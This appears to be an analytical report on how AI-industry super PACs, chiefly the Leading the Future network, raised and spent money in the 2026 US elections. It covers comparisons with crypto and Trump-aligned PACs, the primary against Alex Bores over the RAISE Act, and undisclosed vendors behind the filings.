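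Leading the Future may not have been the richest pro-industry group. Michigan Public reported that Meta, Facebook's owner, funds separate super PACs that try to shape AI policy in Texas and California. An anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), put two Meta-backed committees at $45 million and $20 million in June but found only $1.9 million in spending by the company's groups. If the larger committee still had most of its money at the end of that month, it held more than Leading the Future. Figures from an anonymous source can't settle this, but they are a reason to be careful about calling Leading the Future the largest.

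### Fairshake, the model

Fairshake put around $200 million of crypto money into the 2024 elections. According to Sledge, it built a huge reserve in public view and used it to punish candidates who opposed the industry's preferred rules and to run ads for friendly or possibly friendly candidates in both parties. The reserve was also meant to deter other politicians from opposing those rules.

Besides Vlasto, Leading the Future and Fairshake share a major donor, Andreessen Horowitz. Fairshake also passes most of its money to one affiliate for Republicans and another for Democrats. EconoTimes' *Reuters Estimates $176 Million in U.S. Crypto Midterm Spending* (2026) reports that $139 million of the $169.5 million Fairshake paid out through October 14 went to affiliated committees.

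Fairshake, however, was much bigger. It began 2026 with $193 million (Daodu, 2026, *Fairshake Has $193 Million for the Midterms*), while Leading the Future had $39.3 million. By November 11, Fairshake and its two main affiliates had spent about $155 million for and against candidates, according to PaidForPolitics' *Crypto* (2026). That is about four times what Leading the Future's network spent. In the Ohio Senate race alone, crypto groups spent $64 million, about twice Leading the Future's July balance, with $40 million supporting the Republican Jon Husted and $24 million opposing the Democrat Sherrod Brown.

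Crypto groups also spread their attacks across more candidates. They spent about a third of their money opposing candidates, including Brown, the independent Dan Osborn in Nebraska and the Democrat Juliana Stratton in Illinois. Leading the Future's network spent 22 percent of its money on opposition, almost all of it against Bores, which is weak evidence that it would attack other candidates.

Unlike Leading the Future, Fairshake also had little organized money against it. PaidForPolitics, which sorts spending on each issue by side, lists only one side for crypto, the industry. A candidate who feared Leading the Future could hope for help from Public First or Guardrails Alliance, so its money was less of a threat than the same sum would have been in crypto. Even for Fairshake, the method had limits in 2026. PaidForPolitics calculated that only 25 percent of the crypto money in the decided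 races it scored had backed the winner.

### MAGA Inc. and the scale of the whole election

MAGA Inc., the super PAC aligned with President Trump, had more than $400 million on June 30 (Singh, 2026, *Trump-aligned MAGA Inc builds stockpile of more than $400 million*). Leading the Future's balance was less than 8 percent of that. MAGA Inc. had added at least $100 million since the start of the year, more than Leading the Future's super PACs had received since their founding. The $72.3 million that Gage counted for AI-focused super PACs on all sides was less than a fifth of MAGA Inc.'s balance.

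The Brockmans gave $25 million to Trump's group, MAGA Inc., which was about 6 percent of what it held. The same sum made up about a third of Leading the Future's outside money. AI donors could therefore dominate a group devoted to their own issue with an amount that made them one set of donors among many at MAGA Inc.

MAGA Inc. also shows why a balance should not be treated as a plan to spend. It had spent nearly $377 million in 2024, yet in late July 2026 its money was still largely unused, according to Raw Story's *Trump's war chest hits $400 million* (2026). This was partly because the Supreme Court had recently struck down limits on coordinated campaign spending, according to Datoc and Quarshie's *Supreme Court ruling slows rollout of Trump's gargantuan war chest* (2026).

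## Where the money was spent

By early December 2026, the Leading the Future network had reported spending about $37.6 million for and against federal candidates. More than a third of it went to two contests, a Democratic House primary in New York and a Senate race in South Carolina. The network spent an average of about $500,000 on each of the other 48 candidates, mostly before their primaries.

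These figures come from the network's spending notices, which also show what each payment was for and when the committee made it.

### Reading a notice

American Mission's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), filed on the evening of June 10, is typical. It covers two Republicans running for the Senate, Kevin Hern in Oklahoma and Barry Moore in Alabama:

| Candidate | Purpose | Paid or ordered | Amount |
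|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin Hern | Media placement, text messages | June 5 | $101,980.44 |
| Kevin Hern | Media placement, media production | June 8 | $118,636.11 |
| Barry Moore | Media placement, text messages | June 8 | $320,584.69 |
| Barry Moore | Media production | June 5 | $9,500.00 |
| Total | | | $550,701.24 |

The two payments for Hern total $220,616.55. The form's running total for Hern's race is the same, so this was the first money American Mission had reported there. The messages reached the public on June 9. One company in Reno, Nevada, received all four payments. The form's signer certifies, under penalty of perjury, that the committee did not coordinate the spending with a candidate or party.

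This notice shows that American Mission bought ads and sent texts supporting Hern, but it doesn't include their content or the group's reason for choosing him.

Notices can also contain mistakes. Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) from June 11, signed by Josh Vlasto, lists $68,038.72 in mail and text messages for Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, and places him in the state's 25th district. Torres represents the 15th district, while Joseph Morelle, whom Think Big also supported, represents the 25th. The running total beside the entry is $425,823.95, roughly the sum of the new spending and the $358,000 that *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* had just logged for Morelle. Either the name or the district is wrong, but the notice alone doesn't show which.

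Committees can amend a notice after filing it. In March, according to the same anonymous tracker, the rival super PAC Jobs and Democracy withdrew about $1 million in reported spending against Jesse Jackson Jr., a House candidate in Illinois, by changing every line to zero. Transformer's *About This Tracker* says its software collects new FEC data every six hours and replaces a filing when it is amended. Totals on such sites can therefore fall.

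### Totals by party and candidate

Citation Needed counts 243 separate expenditures by the network, which works out to about $155,000 each. Think Big spent $18.7 million, American Mission $16.3 million and Building the Future $2.5 million. These are the largest sums by candidate:

| Candidate | Race | For or against | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores (D) | New York, House district 12 | Against | $8.2 million |
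| Darline Graham (R) | South Carolina, Senate | For | $5.2 million |
| Jesse Jackson Jr. (D) | Illinois, House district 2 | For | $1.4 million |
| Julia Letlow (R) | Louisiana, Senate | For | $1.2 million |
| Ben McAdams (D) | Utah, House district 1 | For | $1.1 million |
| Ritchie Torres (D) | New York, House district 15 | For | $1.1 million |
| Melissa Bean (D) | Illinois, House district 8 | For | $1.1 million |
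| Joseph Morelle (D) | New York, House district 25 | For | $986,000 |

To the nearest $100,000, all of the network's opposition spending went against Bores. Transformer lists 17 candidates for Think Big: 16 Democrats it supported and Bores, whom it opposed. The network spent nothing against any Republican.

Half of the total supported Republicans, but the balance between the parties changed a great deal during the year. An earlier copy of Citation Needed's tracker, from July, makes it possible to separate the spring from what followed:

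| | By July | By early December | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting Republicans | $9.3 million | $18.8 million | $9.5 million |
| Supporting Democrats | $7.2 million | $10.6 million | $3.4 million |
| Opposing Democrats | $8.0 million | $8.2 million | $0.2 million |
| Total (rounded separately) | $24.7 million | $37.6 million | $12.9 million |

As of July, the network had spent more on races involving Democrats than on Republicans, largely because of Bores. Nearly three-quarters of what it added afterward supported Republicans, but more than half of that Republican money was for one candidate, Darline Graham. Excluding that spending, the network added about $4.3 million for Republicans and $3.4 million for Democrats.

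### Primaries, safe seats and incumbents

The network had spent about two-thirds of the money by July because its spending followed the primary calendar. For example, Think Big reported on May 8 that it had spent $276,000 to support Representative Val Hoyle of Oregon, eleven days before her primary.

In a district that reliably elects one party, the primary effectively decides who goes to Congress. Fewer people vote in primaries than in general elections, so the same budget reaches each voter more often. The network said it was looking for such seats. In April it pledged $1.5 million for Jim Kingston in Georgia, Aaron Flint in Montana and Chris McGowan in Iowa. Fox News described their districts as reliably Republican but noted that all three had primary opponents, so outside money could decide the races. By late May, American Mission had reported spending about $1.8 million on Kingston and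 Flint alone.

Much of the Democratic money, though, went to candidates likely to win anyway. Think Big supported 16 Democrats and spent about $5.9 million on the 11 who were sitting members of Congress. It spent another $3.7 million on three former members trying to return, Jackson, Bean and McAdams. The remaining $1 million went to two candidates who had never served in Congress, Daniel Koh in Massachusetts and Jeremy Moss in Michigan.

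Some of this spending seems to have had little to do with local conditions. In May, Think Big bought the same $556,000 package of digital ads for Rob Menendez in New Jersey and Jimmy Panetta in California. A month later, American Mission spent $556,150 on media placement for Thomas Feely, a Republican in an Arizona House primary, according to Citation Needed's *Recent expenditures*. If the groups had based their spending on what each race needed, the three amounts would probably have differed more.

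At least part of the money is better explained as an attempt to win goodwill than as an attempt to change election outcomes. Matt Sledge, who analyzed the spending for The Intercept, suggested in *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) that the aim may be to gain a few friends in Congress. He said it can be "just as good to have a few people who can stop regulation" as to have people who can pass laws. This fits well with American Mission's $260,000 for Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who co-wrote the draft bill to override state AI laws for three years.

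Defending Our Values, the Republican arm of the rival Public First network, had already spent $808,000 supporting Hern when American Mission began supporting him too. The two networks disagree about AI regulation, so they can't both have been right that Hern agreed with them on policy, unless they were interested in different parts of his record. He was also the strong favorite, and both networks probably wanted to be on good terms with a future senator. American Mission spent another $252,901 on him on July 2, this time for the general election, which was four months away in a heavily Republican state.

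### The general election

In late October, Sledge reported that only 5 percent of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races. The figure covers the Leading the Future and Public First networks together. They had spent $50.7 million on primaries and $8.5 million on the general election, so about $3 million had gone to contested general election races.

Leading the Future's network had spent $7.4 million on general election races by October 26, and 31 percent of that, about $2.3 million, went to competitive races, according to Bot Mutiny. All of the $2.3 million supported Darline Graham. The races were classified as competitive using ratings from the analytics site FiftyPlusOne, and another forecaster could classify them differently. Citation Needed, for instance, uses ratings from the Cook Political Report, which it stopped updating in late October, as its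 *Elections* explains.

Most of the $50.7 million went to primaries whose outcome was in doubt, above all the one in New York. The 5 percent figure shows only that the networks avoided close races between a Republican and a Democrat, including those that could decide control of Congress.

Sledge's sources put this down to public anger. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign finance, said the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Public anger could well explain why the network spent so little in the fall while it still had $34 million. It explains the choice of safe seats less well, because the network was already concentrating on them in April. A group that wants allies in both parties also has reason to avoid contests where helping one party's candidate would anger the other party's leaders.

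Support from an AI super PAC could also hurt a candidate in a close race. In North Carolina's first district, an ad attacked the Republican Laurie Buckhout for having it. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) cites this ad and counts 136 federal and governors' races with paid messages about holding tech companies accountable. The ads show that campaigns thought the subject was worth paying for, but Tech Oversight's claim that they worked needs other evidence, because the group campaigns against those companies and wants Democrats to keep using the message.

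### South Carolina and Building the Future

The network spent more on Darline Graham than on any other candidate it supported. Her brother, Senator Lindsey Graham, died in office. Governor Henry McMaster appointed her to finish the senator's term, and she ran for a full one after President Trump told her to, according to NOTUS's *Darline Graham Takes Over Lindsey Graham’s Leadership PAC*. American Mission had spent $374,286 supporting her brother before it began spending on her, according to Citation Needed.

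The network spent between $1.7 million and $2.9 million on her in the last week or so of the campaign. Its general election total for her was about $2.3 million on October 26, and its final figure for her is $5.2 million, of which up to $1.2 million may have gone to her primary runoff. The record for those last days should be nearly complete, because the lower reporting threshold applied after October 14, according to the FEC's *24- and 48-Hour Reports of Independent Expenditures periods*.

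This late spending somewhat changes the results of The Intercept's analysis. If South Carolina was the network's only contested general election race, such races received 11 to 14 percent of its spending on candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported two days after the vote that the money had not saved the seat.

Nearly half of the support for Graham came from Building the Future, the network's newest super PAC. Build American AI, the network's nonprofit arm, announced the super PAC on August 31 along with a campaign for data centers, the large computing facilities that AI companies need and that many communities were resisting. The campaign was to start in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin and expand as state legislatures drafted bills for their 2027 sessions, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground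 states* (2026). The campaign presented Colorado, Georgia and Texas as models for other states. The new super PAC would back state and federal candidates who agreed with it and oppose those who didn't, but the group said it was focusing on issues rather than particular races for now.

By December, however, the only federal candidate on Transformer's page for Building the Future was Graham, with $2.51 million. Graham's state, South Carolina, was not among the three starting states or the three models. The notices include no reason for the choice. The super PAC may have served mainly as another account for the network's largest race, or it may have done its data center work in state contests, which federal notices do not cover.

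### What the ads talked about

Koltai analyzed more than 300 online video ad campaigns from both AI networks and found that they often did not mention AI, the issue the donors cared about. Early in the year, the main subjects were immigration enforcement, Trump and health care, according to NBC News. In Illinois, where Think Big supported Jackson and Bean, ads were about the Affordable Care Act, according to Political Bytes (2026), a site that summarizes news reports.

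American Mission's ad for Chris Gober before the Texas primary in March came a little closer to mentioning AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the ad called him a "Trump conservative" who "knows how to win a fight" and praised his support for technology investment in Texas to "defeat China", but never explicitly mentioned AI. A voter who knew about Leading the Future could have recognized its argument about competition with China, but most people would have seen an ordinary Republican ad.

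A figure for airtime alone can miss a large part of what a super PAC spent on a race. The media tracking firm AdImpact put the cost of airing the Gober ad at about $372,000. American Mission's notices, which also cover production and other kinds of messages, listed $748,000 in spending for Gober by March 5, about twice as much.

AI's unpopularity can't be the whole reason Leading the Future left it out of its ads, since the Public First network did the same. Public First's ads for Carlos De La Cruz, a Republican, and Colin Allred, a Democrat, took opposite lines on Trump in the same state, and neither mentioned AI. Because the network favors safeguards, it would have had good reason to raise the subject if it expected voters to choose on that basis. Both sides apparently used whatever issues they thought would move the voters in each race, as single-issue groups in other fields have long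 done. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, said in February that the debate over AI was still in its infancy.

By the fall AI policy had become more prominent, and Sledge noticed general election candidates competing to appear more in favor of AI safety and regulation than their opponents. But the network had spent most of its money before then, on ads that gave voters no reason to think about AI policy, so Leading the Future's wins in the primaries are poor evidence that voters agreed with it on the issue.

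### Spending outside the notices

The $37.6 million does not include the network's overhead or its work in state politics, such as the $3 million for American Mission Florida. The public radio station WYSU (2026) reported that the network was also spending money to support Byron Donalds's campaign for governor of Florida. In May, Leading the Future endorsed 16 state legislators in eight states, all Republicans. Build American AI was to support them through "paid awareness campaigns". These are issue ads, so no filing shows what they cost.

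The network also did not report spending on every candidate it said it would support. In April, it said it would back five House Democrats: Josh Gottheimer, Sam Liccardo, Yvette Clarke, Suhas Subramanyam and Jimmy Gomez. Only Clarke appears in Think Big's totals, with about $290,000. The other four may have benefited from issue ads, or the network may have decided its endorsement was enough.

Build American AI said in late August that it had $50 million in the bank, according to the news site Sludge (2026). No public filing confirms this, but if the figure is accurate, the nonprofit alone had more money than the network's super PACs spent on federal candidates in the whole election.

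A zero on a tracker can also mean missing data. Transformer lists $0 raised, $0 spent and $0 in cash for Building the Future, next to the super PAC's spending on Graham. The zeros date from September 30, before the group began advertising.

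## The New York primary against Alex Bores

Leading the Future's network spent $8.16 million trying to keep Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, out of Congress. He lost the Democratic primary on June 23, 2026, by 4,303 votes. The winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the AI safety law that made Bores a target. The ads may have caused Bores's defeat, but nobody can separate their effect from Lasher's other advantages. There is little sign so far that they scared other legislators away from regulating AI.

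### Bores and the RAISE Act

Bores has a master's degree in computer science and worked at the data company Palantir from 2014 to 2019. He has represented Manhattan's Upper East Side in the State Assembly since 2023. He and State Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025.

The bill they passed, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train the largest AI models. It was meant to prevent "critical harm", which it defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to result either from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting on its own in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

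Before releasing a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, publish it with sensitive parts removed, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model. The strictest clause would have banned the release of any model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Only the state attorney general could have sued.

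Governor Kathy Hochul answered with a rewrite taken almost word for word from SB 53, a weaker California law, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). The sponsors then bargained some of their provisions back. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives the final thresholds and penalties:

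| | Bill the legislature passed | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | More than $100 million spent on training | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Dangerous models | Ban on release | No ban |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including for imminent threats | Within 72 hours of learning of an incident |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

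The sponsors won a 72-hour deadline, compared with 15 days in Hochul's draft, and a new state office to oversee AI. The revenue threshold was a loss for them, because a startup can raise billions from investors and train a very powerful model while earning almost nothing. Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, and the amendment with the final wording on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect in January 2027.

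### Backing the law and opposing its author

Leading the Future came to endorse the final law while still paying for ads against the man who wrote it. The endorsement fits the group's main complaint, which is the patchwork of state laws. Industry lobbyists had pushed for a text closer to California's, arguing that state laws should be uniform, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Tech:NYC (2025), a trade group, welcomed the result as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy".

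Bores saw the law as a beginning. He told City & State that it proved California's law was "not the ceiling on AI safety", and in IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* he said it had "raised the floor". A group that could accept the final text might still not want its author in Congress, where he could help write the national framework and would presumably ask for more than the New York law requires.

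Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who founded the tech trade group Chamber of Progress, offers another explanation in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). He says such spending is partly a signal to other politicians, and that Leading the Future wanted to show them that anyone who pushes AI rules without the industry's input will face attacks.

The timing fits both explanations. The network chose Bores as its target in November 2025, when the stronger version of the bill was still awaiting Hochul's signature. It kept attacking him for six months after she weakened the bill, so the bill can't have been its only reason.

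### The campaign

The seat opened when Representative Jerry Nadler announced his retirement in September 2025, and Bores entered the race in October. The district runs roughly from 14th to 110th Street in Manhattan and is solidly Democratic, according to West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race* (2026).

By December 20, The Tech Oversight Project (2025) was describing Bores as the first politician Leading the Future had named as a target, and the super PAC as "spending millions against him". The spending claim was premature, since the network's three super PACs had spent a total of less than $2 million outside the network by the end of the year. Think Big spent the millions in 2026. Its spending against Bores had passed $7.6 million by June and finished at $8.16 million, according to Transformer.

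A main theme of the ads, which had little to do with AI safety, was Bores's time at Palantir. The company works for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), an agency that Manhattan Democrats strongly dislike. Bores says he left because the company renewed its ICE contract. Bloomberg News later reported conflicting accounts of his departure, which he disputed. The Palantir attack was an odd one for a network whose supporters include Joe Lonsdale, one of the company's founders.

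Late in the close race, a supporter's fundraising appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, also accused the industry of running dishonest ads and sponsoring influencers without disclosing it.

### The money for Bores, and for Lasher

Sledge counts $21.3 million in spending by the two main AI networks for and against Bores. Subtracting Think Big's $8.16 million leaves about $13.1 million from the Public First network in his favor. Rogelberg puts the total from all the AI safety groups that supported him at $19 million. The two counts are compatible if other groups spent about $6 million. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, had pledged $3.5 million, according to Fortune (2026), and Guardrails Alliance also supported Bores.

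Roughly two-thirds of the $19 million spent supporting Bores or attacking his opponents came in the last two and a half weeks before the primary. In the first week of June, the total had reached about $6.5 million.

On these numbers, AI groups spent more than twice as much for Bores as against him. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, separately put $10 million behind Lasher. Together, he and Think Big spent about $18 million opposing Bores or backing Lasher, compared with $19 million spent for Bores. In the winter, Bores had seemed likely to be heavily outspent, but the two sides ended up nearly even.

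Bores had been campaigning against tech billionaires, but by June one was paying for part of his defense. Lasher and another candidate, Jack Schlossberg, used Larsen's support to argue that Bores would be a puppet of the crypto industry.

### The result

| Candidate | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Micah Lasher | 41,940 | 38.9% |
| Alex Bores | 37,637 | 34.9% |
| Jack Schlossberg | 11,719 | 10.9% |
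| Nina Schwalbe | 7,819 | 7.2% |
| George Conway | 6,588 | 6.1% |
| Others and write-ins | 2,187 | 2.0% |

Schlossberg is a grandson of President John F. Kennedy with a large following on social media. *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center* (Nichols, 2026) describes Schwalbe as a healthcare researcher with a plan to lower the Medicare age gradually, and Conway as a former Republican lawyer who wanted to hold Trump to account. Lasher was a first-term assemblyman who had worked for both Nadler and Bloomberg. He presented himself as the most experienced candidate, according to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026).

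### Did the ads beat him?

The margin was small enough that they could have. Bores would have won if 2,152 of Lasher's voters, or 2 percent of everyone who voted, had voted for him instead.

The polls don't show obvious damage, though. Bores gained support while the ads were running:

| Poll | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoen Cooperman, February 4–9 | 9% | 8% | 23% |
| GQR, February 25 – March 2 | 11% | 11% | 25% |
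| Hart, March 9–13 | 19% | 14% | 22% |
| Hart, May 6–9 | 21% | 20% | 17% |
| GQR, May 12–14 | 26% | 23% | 14% |
| Emerson, May 16–17 | 20% | 22% | 11% |
| Result, June 23 | 35% | 39% | 11% |

The most useful comparisons are between polls by the same firm, since each firm has its own methods. In GQR's polls, Bores gained 15 points between the winter and May, and Lasher gained 12. In Hart's polls, Bores gained 2 and Lasher gained 6. Both men rose as voters got to know the field, but it isn't clear which rose faster.

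These polls can't support much more than that. Most had 300 to 500 respondents and a margin of error of around 5 points. In late February, three firms polling within about a week of one another had Bores at 11, 20 and 11 percent, a wider spread than chance alone would normally produce. The polls also provide no baseline from before Leading the Future singled him out, since the earliest dates from February, more than two months afterward.

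Supporters of Bores spent heavily in the final weeks. Between the Emerson poll and primary day, he gained about 15 points and Lasher gained 17. Either that spending did very little, or Bloomberg's money and the attack ads offset it.

Lasher also had advantages unrelated to AI. Nadler endorsed him on February 9, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D), George Conway (D), Jack Schlossberg* (2026). Hochul also backed him, as did Erik Bottcher and Liam Elkind, two candidates who had dropped out. Big unions backed Bores, as did Carolyn Maloney, who used to represent the Upper East Side in Congress. But when redistricting put Nadler and Maloney in the same district in 2022, Nadler beat her largely with votes from the Upper West Side, and Lasher inherited that base.

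Lasher also did unexpectedly well on the Upper East Side, Bores's home ground, while Bores won younger areas such as Kips Bay and Hudson Yards. The ads could explain this pattern if older voters saw more of them, but older voters' trust in Nadler could explain it equally well. There is no version of the race without the ads to compare, so the results can't show how many votes the $8.16 million changed, or whether it changed any.

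### Did the attack help him?

Bores argued as early as November 2025 that the attack on him had backfired. After the primary, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode AI, made the same argument in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). He said Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and that the backlash had lifted him "to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat".

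The part about the vote margin is right. The rest is harder to accept, because Lasher was also in single digits in early February and finished ahead of Bores without any AI super PAC attacking him.

The fundraising is better evidence. As of February, most contributions to Bores's campaign came from outside New York City and only 12 percent came from the district, as one would expect of a candidate with a national profile. By early June he had raised $3.65 million to Lasher's $2.62 million. It is also hard to imagine outside groups spending $19 million on a two-term assemblyman if nobody had attacked him first. Larsen described his own money as a counterweight to the attack ads. But raising more money did not guarantee more votes, since Conway raised $6.6 million, the most of any candidate, and came fifth.

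The attack probably made Bores famous and well funded, but WNYC's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* calls it unclear whether it won him more votes than it lost him. Bores blamed AI money for his defeat, in a statement about "a handful of oligarchs determined to prevent any check on their power". That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the attack backfired, unless he meant that it backfired at first and worked in the end.

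Calvin also inferred from Leading the Future's lack of celebration that the group knew it wasn't responsible for the result. When asked about the result, its co-leader Josh Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". But the group may equally have thought the ads worked and seen no benefit in gloating about an unpopular campaign.

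### What the vote said about AI rules

The two leading candidates, Bores and Lasher, agreed on AI. Bores told voters that a vote for his opponents was a vote for unregulated AI. That was unfair to Lasher, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers. In an interview during the campaign, Bores couldn't name a policy on which he and Lasher disagreed. A voter who cared only about AI safety could reasonably have picked either of them.

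Few voters were choosing on that basis anyway. Rogelberg cites a national Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39. AI must have ranked higher in a district that had seen months of coverage about AI money, but probably not high enough to outweigh Nadler's endorsement.

In his victory speech, Lasher told both AI camps that on protecting children, jobs and the environment, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." He also supports AI regulation, so Leading the Future failed if it aimed to keep any supporter of regulation out of the seat. If it aimed only to keep out Bores, who has a computer science degree and would have made AI his main subject in Congress, it got the result it wanted, whether or not the ads were the cause. Kovacevich thought the other side had also fallen short, because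 it had wanted to be able to say it had elected "a vocal AI regulation champion".

### Did it deter other legislators?

Bores warned during the campaign that the spending would discourage other state lawmakers and members of Congress from trying to regulate AI, according to Fortune. If he was right, the ads could have been worth $8 million even if they didn't change any votes in Manhattan.

The claim is plausible but very hard to check, because a bill that a nervous legislator decides not to introduce leaves no record. The observable evidence mostly points the other way. By June 4, less than three weeks before the primary, Bores's colleagues in the New York legislature had watched ads against him for months. That day they passed a one-year moratorium on new data centers, which he had co-sponsored. They also passed his bill requiring companies that make synthetic genes to screen orders for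 dangerous pathogens.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, won his state Senate primary on the same day as New York's primaries. The White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill, and he campaigned against AI super PAC money. Axios concluded from that day's results that challenging the industry "isn't proving politically toxic".

I would expect deterrence to work on a different sort of politician, though.

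Fiefia and Lasher had already taken positions on AI. The legislators most likely to be scared off are those who have never worked on the issue and are deciding whether to start, and they have no reason to announce it if they decide against it.

Such a legislator would also have seen how much rival money supported Bores. Kovacevich pointed out that Public First was sending its own message that anyone who leads on AI regulation can count on its support. He also found it "hard to see another battle like this particular one on the horizon", and the network attacked almost no one else in 2026. Sledge suggests that the New York race may even have pushed the industry to keep a lower profile.

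The 2027 state legislative sessions should offer a better test. If deterrence worked, fewer legislators new to the issue should sponsor AI safety bills than in 2025 and 2026, especially in safe seats like Bores's.

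## What the filings leave out

Super PACs must disclose whom they pay, but Think Big and American Mission reported almost all of their early spending as payments to two obscure companies with mailbox addresses in Nevada. If other firms made the ads, ran the polls and sent the texts, their names are not in the filings. In May 2026, Campaign Legal Center asked the FEC to investigate. Its argument is plausible, but three commissioners rejected a similar one in 2022, and the FEC had too few members to rule on the new complaint before the election.

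The nonprofit Build American AI and the state committee American Mission Florida also spend money that the network's federal reports do not cover. Most of what the public knows about their work comes from state records, reporters and watchdog groups.

### Two companies formed on the same day

Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint* (2026), filed on May 5, covers the two super PACs' spending through late April:

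| | Think Big | American Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $6,715,802 | $4,366,188 |
| Main payee | Lantern Production Consultants LLC | Summit Ridge Media Group LLC |
| Paid to that company | $6,499,447 (96.8%) | $4,152,882 (95.1%) |
| Company formed | October 30, 2025, in Delaware | October 30, 2025, in Delaware |
| Company's address | A mailbox rental shop in Sparks, Nevada | A mail center in Reno, Nevada |
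| Company's other known clients | None | American Mission Florida |

Campaign Legal Center puts American Mission's share at 94.4 percent, but that figure counts only the $4,123,003 that Summit Ridge received for independent expenditures. The payment list attached to the complaint also includes $29,879 in overhead, which raises the share to 95.1 percent.

According to the filings, Lantern and Summit Ridge did almost everything a campaign needs. Think Big paid Lantern for cable, digital and print ads, direct mail, text messages, research, several kinds of consulting and about $600,000 of polling. American Mission paid Summit Ridge for ads, texts, website services and a $2,500 "bank fee". Campaigns usually hire separate specialist firms for these jobs. Neither company had a website, and Campaign Legal Center found no sign that either was looking for customers.

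Judging by the amounts, the companies seem to have been passing on other firms' bills. Several payments are round numbers plus $25. Think Big paid Lantern $20,025, $170,025 and $266,025, for example, and American Mission paid Summit Ridge $354,025 and $511,025. Think Big also reported one payment of $25 for a "payment processing fee". Each company probably received an invoice, added a bank charge for sending the money and billed the super PAC for the total. An ordinary ad agency might do that too, so the pattern isn't evidence of wrongdoing. But it is some evidence that someone else did the work and, because both companies' bills follow it, weak evidence that the same people kept their books.

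On February 13, Think Big made four payments of $555,568 each to Lantern for digital advertising. These match the packages of about $556,000 that the two super PACs bought in May and June. One seller appears to have offered both super PACs a standard package, but the filings don't identify it.

Campaign Legal Center points out that the missing names make the ban on coordination harder to enforce. Under FEC rules, an ad can count as coordinated if a super PAC and a candidate hire the same firm and that firm uses what it knows about the candidate's plans. Reporters and rival campaigns can look for shared vendors by comparing payment lists, but this doesn't work when a list contains little besides Lantern or Summit Ridge. They also can't see how much of the money bought advertising and how much consultants kept as fees.

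The practice continued after the complaint, and American Mission (2026) still named Summit Ridge as its payee in late July. By early December, the two super PACs had reported $35 million in independent expenditures. If they bought all their ads this way, the two companies handled more than three times the $10.65 million described in the complaint.

### The Mondale test

Federal law requires a committee to report the name and address of everyone it pays more than $200 in a year. But a committee that hires an ad agency does not normally have to list the television stations the agency pays. That exception comes from the FEC's *Advisory Opinion 1983-25* (1983). Walter Mondale's presidential campaign had asked whether it could report its payments to a media firm, Consultants '84, without listing the firm's subcontractors.

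The FEC agreed and named the facts it considered significant. Campaign Legal Center treats them as a test with three parts:

| | Consultants '84 | Lantern and Summit Ridge |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identity | A corporation whose two principals held no staff job with the campaign | Delaware companies with unknown owners and staff |
| Arm's-length terms (each side bargains for itself) | Contract under negotiation at arm's length | No public contract |
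| Other clients | Expected other campaign and business clients | No known clients outside the network |

Campaign Legal Center's best evidence is that it searched federal records and found no other committee that had paid either company. Business clients would not appear in those records, but a firm with no website and no public contact details probably has few of them.

The evidence on separate identity is suggestive but incomplete. Both companies exist as legal entities, which satisfies part of the test. They registered in the same state on the same day, so the same person or law firm probably set them up, and Campaign Legal Center thinks people tied to the network were "almost certainly" involved. It concedes that public records don't show whether the companies have officers or employees of their own. The mailbox addresses are weaker evidence than they seem, since American Mission itself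 lists a private mailbox in Henderson, Nevada.

Campaign Legal Center has no direct evidence about how the super PACs and the companies negotiated. It argues that each pair formed at about the same time and depended on each other too much to bargain impartially. Lantern did appear only two weeks after Think Big registered, but American Mission was already ten weeks old when Summit Ridge appeared. A company with one customer can also still negotiate its price. Whether the two sides bargained impartially depends mostly on who owns the companies, because if the super PACs' own staff control them, the super PACs had no independent party to bargain with.

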